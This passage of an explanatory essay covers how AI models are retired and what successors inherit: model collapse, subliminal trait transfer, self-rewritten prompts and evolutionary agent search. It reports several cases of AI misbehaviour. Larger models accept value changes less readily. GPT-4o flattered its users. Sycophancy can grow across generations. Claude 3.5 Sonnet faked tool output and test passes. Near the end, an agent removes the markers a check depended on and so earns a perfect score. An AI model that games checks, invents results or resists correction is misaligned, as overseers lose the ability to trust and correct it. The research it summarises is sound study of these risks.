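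Models scored lower on accepting changes to their values as they became larger. Mazeika and colleagues cautioned that this did not show current models actively resisting such changes. A low score isn't always a fault, since most people would want a model to dislike a future in which it prefers war. But a model that holds on to good values in this way would also hold on to mistaken ones.

The finding may be compatible with Starlight's, although newer Claude models are generally more capable than older ones and accept retirement more readily. A model might accept being replaced by a successor and still prefer its own values to stay the same. The two studies also examined different models, and a company can train a model of any size to answer differently.

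For now, a model's preferences have little effect on turnover. A model lacks the standing of an eminent scientist and the force of an autocrat, and a company can replace it by loading a different file. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 because the model's users had influence over the company.

### How retirement differs from death

| | Human death | Retirement of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
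| Who decides | Usually nobody | The company that runs the model |
| Criterion | Age, illness or accident, regardless of the person's beliefs | Cost, demand, age and the company's judgment of the successor |
| Can an incumbent be exempt? | No | Yes, as with Claude Opus 3 |
| Is it reversible? | No | Yes, as long as someone keeps the weights |
| Do many copies go at once? | No, each person is unique and people usually die one at a time | Yes, the company can stop every copy it runs on the same day |

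Human generations overlap, as Hume pointed out, but a company can switch off a model in use in millions of conversations and replace it the same day. This removes any serious fault in the old model from all those conversations at once, but it introduces the new model's faults just as quickly.

Anima Labs thinks that comparing retirement with death makes retirement look too harmless. Weights preserve a model's behaviour, but users form new habits and communities break up, so a model that returns years later will not have the same place among them. The company may also never bring the model back. Anima Labs adds that people who die still influence the world through their writings and students, whereas a stored file influences nothing. That is true of the file, but a retired model's text can still influence its successors through their training data.

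For error correction, the most important difference is in the criterion. The replacement formula assumes that members leave at the same rate whatever they believe. Suppose instead that members with the true view leave at a yearly rate dT and members with the false view at a rate dF. As before, a share p of newcomers holds the true view, and x is the share of the whole group that does. The group stops changing when it loses as many holders of the true view to newcomers with the false one as it gains in the other direction:

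(1 - p) dT x = p dF (1 - x)

Rearranging gives

x / (1 - x) = [p / (1 - p)] × (dF / dT)

If departures don't depend on beliefs, dF equals dT and the share of the group holding the true view settles at p, as in the original formula. Suppose instead that half the newcomers hold the true view and that the person who removes members is three times as likely to remove those who disagree with them. Eventually, 75 percent of the group will hold the true view if that person is right, but only 25 percent will if that person is wrong.

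An AI company also chooses what its new models learn. If it trains three-quarters of them to share its opinion, and is again three times as likely to retire models that don't, the share of models holding the true view reaches 90 percent when the company is right and only 10 percent when it is wrong. A company can therefore correct an error it recognises much faster than death could. But if it shares the error, it may retire the models that avoided it.

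The companies' lists suggest that they seldom retire models for their beliefs. Anthropic generally serves a model for at least a year and then retires it to make room for newer ones, which resembles a compulsory retirement age. The company's opinions matter more when it trains a successor and decides whether the new model is good enough to release. In James March's model of organisational learning, an organisation could correct its code of beliefs by learning from recruits who happened to know better. But a new AI model has already learned what the company chose to teach it, and it must pass tests that the company runs.

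OpenAI was late to recognise an error in GPT-4o. The Decoder blames the company for making the model flatter its users to keep them engaged. If that is right, OpenAI had to change its aim before replacing GPT-4o, because another model trained for the same purpose would have had the same fault. The reports from doctors and users gave it reasons to make that change.

Scientists who share an error can also train and appoint people who agree with them. But they can't choose every newcomer to their field, and outsiders may move in when they die, as Azoulay and colleagues found. The managers who choose a company's training aims, by contrast, can stay in their posts while its models change every year or so.

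Stored weights offer a partial remedy, because researchers who suspect an error can load older models to find out when it first appeared. But Anthropic has promised to keep the weights only for as long as the company exists, and it acknowledges that outside researchers lose access when it retires a model. After that, only Anthropic's employees can examine the weights, and the mistake they need to find may be Anthropic's own.

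## What AI successors inherit: experiments of 2025 and 2026

Companies build new AI models partly from old ones, so a retired model can still influence the models that replace it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and the habit grew from one generation to the next. OpenAI traced the habit to training for a personality called Nerdy, which rewarded a playful style. Some of the rewarded answers happened to mention goblins, and the mentions then rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy personality as in answers with it. According to OpenAI, later training can spread a rewarded habit further, especially when it reuses a model's own answers as examples.

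### Channels of inheritance

A successor inherits most directly through the weights. Developers can continue training an old model instead of starting from random numbers, and the successor then begins with everything the old model had learned, including its mistakes.

Models also inherit from earlier models through text, because people publish what models write and developers later collect it with the rest of the web. In distillation, developers do this deliberately by training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that students reproduce their teacher's characteristic sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, even in answers that played no part in their training.

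Older models also act as graders. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that almost all developers now train their models towards answers that users, paid raters or other models prefer. Earlier models often write the candidate answers or choose between them. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, cites research in which models used as graders favoured answers from their own family. Training on such judgments would reward a successor for resembling its grader.

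Finally, developers write specifications, which describe how a model should behave, and can reuse them for successive models. In constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model acts as the grader and judges answers against a written list of principles, which serves as the specification.

Mannheim's "fresh contact" requires newcomers who have no earlier outlook, but a new AI model's weights may already contain its predecessor's outlook before it is trained on any new text. If so, p in the replacement formula depends on the predecessors' views, as it does when human newcomers copy their elders.

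### Copies that lose knowledge and copies that go out of date

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured this dependence in small language models. Earlier researchers had found that when each generation learns from the last one's output, the lineage loses rare things first and its writing becomes narrower, which they call model collapse. Le argues that model collapse combines two problems that researchers studying human culture had already separated.

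In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled a population whose members learn a skill by copying its best practitioner. Most copies are worse than the original. In a small population, there may be too few learners for any of them to surpass the original, so a complex skill can disappear even though it is still useful.

The other problem is that the world changes. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled people who either make the effort to find out for themselves how to behave or copy someone else without effort. Even a perfect copy is no use if the right behaviour has changed since someone first learned it.

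Le put both problems into one equation. Let q(t) be the share of facts that generation t of a lineage has right. Then

q(t+1) = φ + (1 - φ) σ (1 - u) q(t)

Here φ is the chance that fresh data teach the successor a given fact. If they don't, σ is the chance that text copied from the predecessor carries the fact over intact, and u is the chance that the fact has changed since the last generation. In terms of the replacement formula, d is 1, because the new model replaces the old one completely, and the right-hand side is p. After many generations the share settles at

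q* = φ / (1 - (1 - φ) σ (1 - u))

Suppose fresh data supply 30 percent of the facts in each generation (φ = 0.3) and copying is perfect (σ = 1). If the world never changes, q* is 1, because the lineage keeps whatever it learns and eventually learns everything. If 10 percent of the facts change in each generation (u = 0.1), q* is 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81. If 40 percent change, q* is about 0.52.

A second equation, which is an approximation, gives the share z of facts for which the lineage still has an old value:

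z(t+1) = (1 - φ) σ (u q(t) + z(t))

Adding the two equations removes u, so the sum of q and z settles at φ / (1 - (1 - φ)σ) however fast the world changes. Imperfect copying therefore determines how many facts the lineage has no answer for, and change in the world determines how many of its answers are out of date. If copying keeps 80 percent of facts and φ is still 0.3, the lineage has no answer for 32 percent of them. If u is 0.1, it has correct answers for 60 percent and outdated answers for 8 percent.

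The second equation also shows how quickly a lineage corrects an outdated answer, which survives each generation with probability (1 - φ)σ. If copying is perfect and fresh data supply the fact 30 percent of the time (φ = 0.3), half of the outdated answers are gone after about two generations. At 5 percent, this takes 13 or 14 generations. Replacing models more often does not help unless people have written down the right answer where the new models will read it.

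### Rare words in a world that stays the same

Le first tested imperfect copying alone, using word trigram models, which pick each word mainly by how often it followed the previous two in the training text. The first generation learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each later generation learned from the same amount of text, made up of its predecessor's output and, in some lineages, a share of fresh sentences from the book. Le then counted the rare words (those outside the book's 1,000 most frequent) that remained in the training text. The table gives the results for Darwin after twelve generations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text by people.

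| Training text of each generation | Rare words remaining | Growth in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor's output only | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10 percent fresh | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30 percent fresh | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50 percent fresh | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All earlier texts kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

Chance explains nearly all of this loss. A word that occurs once in 30,000 words has a 37 percent chance, (1 - 1/30,000)^30,000, of being absent from the next 30,000. Only fresh text can then bring it back. Le predicted the losses from word frequencies alone, without fitting any parameters, and was never off by more than 3 percentage points. Biologists use the same calculation for rare genes in small populations, where immigrants can restore lost genes as fresh text restores lost words. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), which also studies simple word models, finds that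 rare words and phrases disappear first.

Le then repeated the test with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights that was already trained on a large amount of text. Every generation started again from the original weights. Without any fresh data, 59 percent of the rare words remained after ten generations, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. This is probably because each generation gets back the vocabulary stored in the original weights.

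Developers usually filter model-written text before training on it, and a bad filter makes the loss of rare words worse. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's output that the model rated most likely, 5 percent of the rare words remained, compared with 57 percent when Le kept a random half. This filter selects whatever is already common, and an older model that grades answers by how closely they resemble its own writing might have the same effect. Le expects filters that check text against the world to do better and cites other researchers' results that support this, but did not test one.

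Lineages also drift in style. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight open models for five generations on a shared pool of one another's text. All eight drifted towards a style with fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". When Phi-2 wrote 90 percent of the pool, the drift fell about two and a half generations behind, but the other models came no closer to Phi-2's writing than when all eight contributed equally. Human text making up a quarter or half of the pool slowed the drift without changing its path. Five generations may be too few to show whether human text would eventually have stopped the drift, the way fresh sentences stopped the loss of rare words in Le's experiment.

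### Two thousand facts that change

To study false beliefs rather than missing words, Le invented 2,000 people, so OPT-125m could not have learned about them beforehand, and gave each a home in one of 50 cities. Fresh text stated where people currently lived, in 16 different wordings. It mentioned the 200 most prominent people hundreds of times each and the 1,000 least prominent about once each. Between generations, each person moved to another city with probability u.

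Le compared three kinds of lineage. In the first, each generation continued from its predecessor's weights. In the second, each restarted from OPT-125m's original weights. Generations in both learned from a mixture of fresh text and their predecessor's output. The third learned only from fresh text. The table gives the share of people whose current city the models named correctly, averaged over generations six to ten, where 30 percent of the mixture was fresh. The figures in brackets give the share for whom the models named an earlier city.

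| u | Inherited weights | Restarted weights | Fresh text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% (0%) | 19% (0%) | 55% |
| 0.05 | 55% (5%) | 20% (2%) | 53% |
| 0.1 | 50% (8%) | 18% (3%) | 53% |
| 0.2 | 40% (14%) | 15% (5%) | 52% |
| 0.4 | 28% (21%) | 12% (8%) | 53% |

When nothing changed, inheriting the weights gave the best result, because each generation added what it learned to what it had inherited. The advantage over entirely fresh training disappeared between u = 0.05 and u = 0.1. If a company replaces its models every 14 months, u = 0.1 describes facts that change about once in 12 years. With a half-fresh mixture, inherited weights stayed ahead up to u = 0.2. With only 10 percent fresh text, they were behind even when nothing changed.

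Restarting and then learning from copied text gave the worst result at every rate of change and with every mixture. Discarding the old weights removes their errors, but the predecessor's text brings some of them back, and most of the knowledge is lost. Unlike March's simulated organisation, Le's lineages have no way to identify newcomers with more accurate knowledge.

The comparison with fresh training is somewhat uneven because that lineage received more than three times as much fresh text per generation as the lineages in the other columns. Le also did not test a lineage that inherited its weights and learned only from fresh text, which might have beaten all three when facts changed slowly.

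Le's equation predicted the accuracy of the restarted lineages well. With φ and σ estimated in the unchanging world, its average error in the changing worlds was about 2 percentage points for moderately common facts and 1 point for rare ones. It failed for the most common facts, where the unchanging world provided too little information to estimate φ and σ separately. It also described the inheriting lineages poorly, since fresh text can overwrite an old value directly in the weights.

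Inheriting weights did worse than restarting in another experiment. Le trained OPT-125m on summaries of computer science papers written between 2023 and 2026, with 30 percent fresh text. Models trained only on fresh text gave correct rare words about 1.6 times the probability that restarted lineages did, and 2.3 times the probability that inheriting lineages did. The inheriting lineages were still getting worse. Replacing all the summaries in every generation made little difference, because newer papers mostly add words and seldom make older papers false. Carrying weights forward helped models remember who lived where, but they gradually lost the general vocabulary they had started with.

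These models are tiny (a model with a trillion weights is 8,000 times the size of OPT-125m), and Le's invented people have only one attribute each. AI developers also keep large archives of older human writing. In the word experiment, keeping every earlier text prevented any loss of rare words, but when facts change, an archive would also preserve statements that are no longer true, an effect Le did not test.

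### Who supplies the fresh data

Fresh data come from people, who can now ask a model instead of finding something out. Le added this choice to the equation. Finding out always gives the right answer, worth 1, but costs c. Asking costs almost nothing and gives the right answer with probability a, the model's accuracy. As long as a is greater than 1 - c, more people ask and fewer write down anything they have discovered, so the next model has less to learn from and becomes less accurate. This continues until

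a = 1 - c

If finding out reduces a person's payoff by 0.3, the model ends up 70 percent accurate, however large it is. People are then no better off on average than they were before the model existed. This is known as Rogers' paradox, and it arises because copying takes less effort than finding out, so it spreads until it no longer brings any gain.

With perfect copying, the share of fresh text needed to hold the model at that level is

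f* = u (1 - c) / (c (1 - u))

If c is 0.3 and u is 0.05, f*, the share of people who have to keep finding things out for themselves, is about 12 percent. It rises to about 18 percent if models write 30 percent of all text directly. If copying preserves only 90 percent of facts, Le's fuller formula raises f* from 12 to 29 percent. Some people must keep finding things out even in a world that never changes, to replace the facts that copying loses.

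The most pessimistic conclusion depends on learning taking the same effort for everyone. When Le varied that effort evenly between 0 and 0.6, with models writing 30 percent of the text, the average benefit rose from 0.70 to 0.84, and the gains went to the people who found learning hardest. Easy checking also helps. If checking an answer takes an effort of only 0.05, and people look it up properly when it is wrong, the model settles at about 93 percent accuracy. Le derived these results from algebra and simulated people, and nobody has tested them on real users.

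### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A tendency that a model has inherited is harder to notice than a factual error, which people can look up. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before training. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

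In these experiments the teacher and student had to come from the same original model, or from models that behaved alike. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why. Suppose that both start with the same weights, and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For any question, the teacher's output shifts by about Jd, where J is the matrix that describes how each weight affects the output. A student that takes one small step towards imitating the shifted output changes its own weights in proportion to J^T J d. To see whether the student has moved the same way as the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

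d · (J^T J d) = |Jd|²

A square is never negative, so the student's step cannot move it in the opposite direction from the teacher's, whatever the questions were about. If the two models start from different weights, their matrices differ and the guarantee no longer holds.

Later experiments qualified both parts of this account. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models if the questions cover a wide range of subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested preferences for 30 colours and other traits, reports that a student sometimes acquires a related preference more strongly than the one its teacher has. A successor can therefore inherit a tendency that its predecessor's makers never saw.

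Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters much in practice. Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition. The rank sets the size of the addition. When the teacher favored wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9 percent before training to 21 percent at rank 8, 50 percent at rank 32 and 22 percent at rank 256. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, and nearly disappeared when they removed the standard instructions that had accompanied the training examples.

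This is a strong objection to assuming that every model trained on another's output inherits its hidden traits. It is inconclusive for the largest models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its customers' training runs work. It is also unknown whether a company training its own successor model would pass on traits in this way.

### Traits over ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the procedure from one student to a chain of ten. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that favoured owls and had it generate numbers. Each later generation was a new copy of the original model, trained only on its predecessor's numbers. When asked about animals, the first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, its student in 56 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21 percent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

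The team also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the original model's in the direction of the change caused by the owl training. The tenth generation still showed about 57 percent of the teacher's shift. When the team removed the standard instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but part of the shift remained. Adding that generation's shift to the original model's activity made the original mention owls in 19 percent of its answers, even without the instructions. A company that tested only the tenth generation's answers without the instructions would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone.

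Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lineages because the teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. In another, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly everything and the trait died out at once. All the lineages used LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' objection applies to them too.

Roe and colleagues tested whether traits can grow stronger as they pass down a lineage. They studied seven traits, including sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck, and trained each generation openly on its predecessor's answers instead of on numbers. When every generation restarted from the same original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. Of 270 runs with free-form documents, 12 showed growth. Growth usually ruined the writing, and one model with the belief in luck ended up producing little but emoji.

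The exception came when Roe and colleagues carried the weights forward and trained each generation to prefer its predecessor's answers over the original model's. The traits then grew stronger across a wide range of settings, and a model could become much more extreme while its answers still read sensibly. Restarting from the original model in each round almost always prevented this.

In Le's experiments, restarting lost most of what the lineage knew, while in Roe and colleagues' it kept tendencies from building up. A developer who carries weights forward keeps more knowledge but also gives an unwanted trait more chance to grow, especially if users reward it. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a natural candidate, because people may keep preferring answers that agree with them. Their models and training sets were small, so the same tradeoff may not hold at commercial scale.

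### Do companies' models share lasting faults?

Commercial lineages are harder to study because companies do not publish what each model inherited from the previous one. Bosnjakovic instead compared the models' answers, testing 18 models from six developers between February and June 2026. Each question was a short passage with a blank, which the model filled by choosing one of five options spaced along a scale. On 14 of the 18 scales, one end was a clear fault, such as deferring to a user's authority against the evidence.

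Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers with complete results on each of these 14 scales and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's W. This is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For m scales and n developers,

W = 12 S / (m² (n³ - n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each developer's rank total and the average total. Anthropic had the lowest, and therefore best, total at 23, followed by OpenAI with 32, Mistral with 39, Google with 53 and Meta with 63. The average is 42, so S is 1,032 and W is 0.53, which is far more agreement than chance would produce. On three scales without a right answer, such as attitudes to existing institutions, the developers showed no consistent order, though three scales would be unlikely to reveal one.

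The agreement is probably weaker than it looks. Bosnjakovic treats the 14 scales as having little in common, but five of them measure kinds of sycophancy and two measure the same fault with the scale reversed. One small model accounts for much of Meta's poor result. Models from the same developer also differed from one another about as much as the developers did.

The size of the faults did change between generations. Bosnjakovic compared a major new version from each of four companies with its predecessor, and the new version scored better in 26 of 30 comparisons. Smaller updates made no consistent difference. Even so, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the oldest Anthropic model in the study, deferred to authority less than the average model from Google, Mistral or Meta. New generations seem to have reduced these faults without changing the companies' ranking much.

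This is only indirect evidence of inheritance. Bosnjakovic pooled each company's models instead of ranking the companies separately in each generation. Successive models from one company also share its staff, methods and sources of data, any of which could give them similar faults without a predecessor passing anything on. The same ambiguity arises in human institutions, where a department may keep its habits because old members teach new ones or because it keeps hiring the same kind of person.

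### Models that rewrite their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) examined inheritance through written text alone. Six models each began with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model could draft new instructions, test them in conversations and adopt them, leaving a handover note for the next version. The process repeated until the model said it was finished or reached a limit, usually 20 rounds. Of the 54 runs, some had no goal, while in others the goal was a happier version of the model or a better one.

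Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version onwards. No model adopted a value that favoured deception or harm. The wording was less stable. Stroganov tracked four groups of terms, for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and in 22 of the 54 runs at least one group disappeared after appearing in an earlier version. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its instructions from 269 words to eight, losing the terms for helpfulness and uncertainty: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

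More rewriting did not produce better instructions. Both Claude models stopped rewriting in every run, usually within a few rounds, while GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine runs and once went on for 101 versions. Stroganov generated answers under the old and new instructions and had the same model compare them without being told which was which. For GPT-4o, none of 20 comparisons showed a reliable difference. GPT-5.1's new instructions were worse in eight of 18 comparisons and better in three. Claude Opus 4.5's were better in seven of ten, though most of the improvement came from its first version.

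In their notes, the models never considered that one good test conversation might be luck. Models that evaluate their own successors this way can mistake a change of wording for an improvement and pass that mistake on to the next version.

The stable values probably came from the weights, which stayed the same throughout. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, and each model's final instructions resembled its own answers more closely than they resembled any other model's answers. The study measured the content of the instructions, and a model can keep the word "honesty" in its instructions while its behaviour changes. When a company replaces a model, it also changes the weights, so the experiment gives little reason to expect written instructions alone to keep a lineage's values stable.

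## Choosing which AI predecessors to keep, 2018 to 2026

In automated searches for better AI systems, a program produces hundreds or thousands of systems, most of them modified copies of earlier ones, and a rule determines which can be copied and modified further. The program can discard the oldest systems, keep all of them, or favour those that do best on a test. Researchers can rerun a search with a different rule and compare the results, but they can't rerun the history of a science with a different retirement age, or a company's model development with its earlier models kept in service.

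### Discarding the oldest

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used evolution to design neural networks that recognise the objects in pictures. Their program started with 100 random designs, trained each one and scored it on 5,000 pictures that it had not seen in training. It then repeated this cycle:

1. Draw 25 designs at random from the 100 and choose the highest-scoring one as the parent.
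2. Copy the parent's design and make one small random change, such as swapping one operation for another.
3. Train the new network from scratch, score it and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest design, however well it scored.

The usual method differed only in the last step, where it removed the worst of the 25 designs in the sample. This greatly affects how many children one design can have. The top design has a 22 percent chance of being in any sample (1 - 0.99^25), so it has about 22 children if it is removed after 100 cycles. If designs are removed only for bad scores, it stays until another design beats it, and it could have more than 4,000 children over a search of 20,000 designs.

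Real and colleagues compared the two methods in five small settings, which differed in their pictures or their sets of possible designs. Removing the oldest gave significantly more accurate networks in four of them. The exception was a setting where training was so slow that the searches had to be very short. In the two settings with the most possible designs, every search that removed the oldest beat every search that removed the worst.

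They suggested that removal by age protects the search against luck. Training involves chance, so the same design scores differently each time it is trained. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A design with a true accuracy of 90 percent will then score 92 or higher about once in 44 trainings. If the program removes only low-scoring designs, one lucky score can shape the rest of the search. If it removes the oldest, the design survives only through its descendants, each of which the program must train and score anew. The chance of three such scores in a row is about one in 85,000.

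To check this idea, Real and colleagues ran a simulation without neural networks, where the only difficulty was random error in the scores. Removing the oldest candidate was never worse, and it was clearly better on harder problems. They called this evidence circumstantial and warned that their findings might not hold for other kinds of search.

Newcomers provide better evidence in this search because each one is a new measurement. But new measurements correct only the errors that vary between measurements. The program scored every design on the same 5,000 pictures, so a design that happened to suit those pictures would keep its advantage every time it was scored, just as every newcomer to the dark room in the 1961 experiment saw the light move.

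The program also kept a list of every design it had tried. A removed design could have no more children, but it could still be among the 20 best designs that Real and colleagues took from each search, enlarged and trained for much longer. Removal was therefore more like retiring a model whose weights the company stores than like death.

The winning design, AmoebaNet-A, set an image recognition record that others soon broke, but the removal rule stayed in use for longer. *Lessons from the Clustering Analysis of a Search Space* (2021) uses it as a baseline. *Hybrid-Quantum Neural Architecture Search for The Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (2025) still recommends deleting the oldest design even if it has the highest score, because the search is bound to find that design again, or a better one. Only an unlimited search could guarantee that, so the list of past designs is a better reason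 to think deletion is safe.

Theoretical support for discarding good solutions was mixed until recently. In *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height*, Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling (2024) proved that in some cases discarding them is exponentially faster. They studied programs that look for a string of n binary digits with as many ones as possible. A string's score is its number of ones, but a few randomly chosen strings also get a bonus of random size. In each round the program makes several altered copies of its current string. One version always moves to the best copy, while the other keeps the current string unless a copy is at least as good.

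With a suitable number of copies, the version that always moves on gets close to the goal after roughly n log n tests. For common types of bonus, the other version needs more tests than any fixed power of n. Once it reaches a string with a bonus, it is more likely to find a string with a slightly larger bonus than a string with enough additional ones to make up for losing the bonus. It therefore moves to overrated strings that are harder and harder to leave, and usually gets further from the goal.

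In this problem a string always gets the same bonus, however often the program tests it, so repeated measurement can't explain the advantage. Discarding helps because it moves the search from the overrated string to neighbours whose scores are accurate. The size of the advantage depends on the bonuses varying. If they are all equal, keeping the best string slows the search by at most a factor of about n log n.

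### Keeping every ancestor

By 2025 researchers were applying evolution to coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test and kept an archive of past versions. Their system changed only the code around the language model, such as its tools and the steps it follows, and left the model's weights unchanged.

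The archive begins with one agent. In each round the system chooses a parent, and a second language model reads the record of one of the parent's failures and suggests a general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, and the system tests the new agent on programming tasks. The system discards any new agent that can no longer edit code and keeps every other agent in the archive permanently, however badly it scores. In the main experiment, it discarded about half of the new agents.

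An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(-10(α - 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine such children has a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves 30 percent and has none has a weight of 0.12, so the system is more than twice as likely to choose it. No agent's chance falls to zero unless it solves every task.

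Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with one feature changed. The table gives the best agent's score on the tasks used in the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
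| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |
| Archive, but always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Archive, but the starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |

The full system's best agent solved 30.7 percent of all the Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent. Without the archive, one bad change handicapped every later agent, and the search made almost no progress. The benefit of branching from weaker agents is less certain. On Polyglot it amounts to four tasks out of 50, although three further runs of the full system gave similar scores. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A search that always modified the best agent so far would probably have abandoned that line.

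Later systems have scored far higher, partly because they use better language models. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised a small open model's score on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 percent by changing only the code around the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 78.3 percent for the same system on 60 SWE-bench tasks.

Liu and colleagues found another use for the archive. Earlier systems used it mainly to rank agents and based each change on a single failure, while theirs compares failures. Suppose a task depends on four parts of an agent's code, one of which is faulty. After one failure, any of the four could be the cause, and changing one at random has a 25 percent chance of reaching the fault. If the agent also fails a second task that shares only two of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, the chance rises to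 50 percent. An agent from another branch that solved the task also helps, because code the two agents share is unlikely to be the cause. A weaker agent can therefore be worth keeping for the one task it handles better than the leader.

### Keeping what scores best

Choosing models by score works well if the score measures what people want. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated what happens when the score only partly measures this. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers. Its value is the good or harm it does in the world, and its signal is how good it looks on a test. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its value is negative and its signal is positive, but the term does not imply an intention to deceive.

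Each generation, every model takes a test. Each question draws on a few of the model's beliefs, and the model's score F is the average signal of those beliefs. A model's chance of being copied into the next generation is proportional to e^(βF), where β sets how strict the selection is. If β is 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 4.5 times as likely to be copied. The true value of the beliefs doesn't affect copying.

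In the simplest version, values and signals follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, which measures how good the test is. Before any selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 - arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The share of beliefs that are harmful but look good is 25 percent if the test is unrelated to value, 10 percent if ρ is 0.8 and zero if the test is perfect. With an unrelated test, selection raised the share from 25 to about 35 percent, because it removed beliefs that looked bad and kept harmful ones that looked good. Stricter selection got the population to its final share sooner but barely changed that share, which stayed between 19 and 21 percent at every β that Eicher tried.

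The best-known result comes from a version with three groups of beliefs. Benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average signal, 0.7, while neutral ones average 0.2. Deceptive beliefs rose from 10 percent of all beliefs to about 32 percent by the end, and from 50 percent to 55 percent when they started at that higher share.

The rise from 10 to 32 percent overstates the effect, because the 10 percent is the size of the deceptive group, while the 32 percent includes every belief, from any group, with a negative value and a positive signal. Neutral beliefs have an average value of only 0.1, so many of them probably met that description from the start. If benign and neutral beliefs each began at 45 percent and selection removed all the neutral ones, the deceptive group would grow from 10 percent to 0.10/0.55, or 18 percent. The test therefore raises the share of harmful beliefs, but mostly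 by removing neutral ones, since it cannot distinguish deceptive beliefs from benign ones.

Eicher then added mutation, which replaces some of a model's inherited beliefs with random ones. Under strict selection, this raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But the models' true value was slightly lower under strict selection than under weak selection. Mutation introduced new beliefs, and selection favored those that raised the score.

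Eicher also tried two changes to the testers. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did not raise test scores and significantly lowered true value. Improving the test's correlation with value over time reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but lowered scores, and the gain in true value was not quite statistically significant. When Eicher combined mutation, changing questions and improving testers, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 points and true value rose, while scores stayed about the same.

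A plausible reason is that better testers can favour good beliefs only if good beliefs keep appearing, and mutation supplies them. March's model of an organisation also required a supply of variety and a way to recognise who knew better. However, Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so the questions may have contributed nothing. Eicher's conclusion also lists test scores among the combined version's significant improvements, which contradicts the reported figures.

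### When a mistake can be undone

An archive lets researchers return to a version from before a mistake, but only if they notice the mistake. Zhang and colleagues found this out when they used their system to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, from inventing tool use. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. Their check looked for markers that the agent's code added to the record of real tool use. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

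One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes to the code, but it had done so by removing the markers that the check looked for. Another agent scored 1.67 by dealing with some of the invented tool use. The archive ranked the first agent higher, so selecting by score would have favored the agent that defeated the check. The ranking did not reveal the problem, but the archive also recorded every change to the code, so the researchers could see what had happened and still had the second agent.

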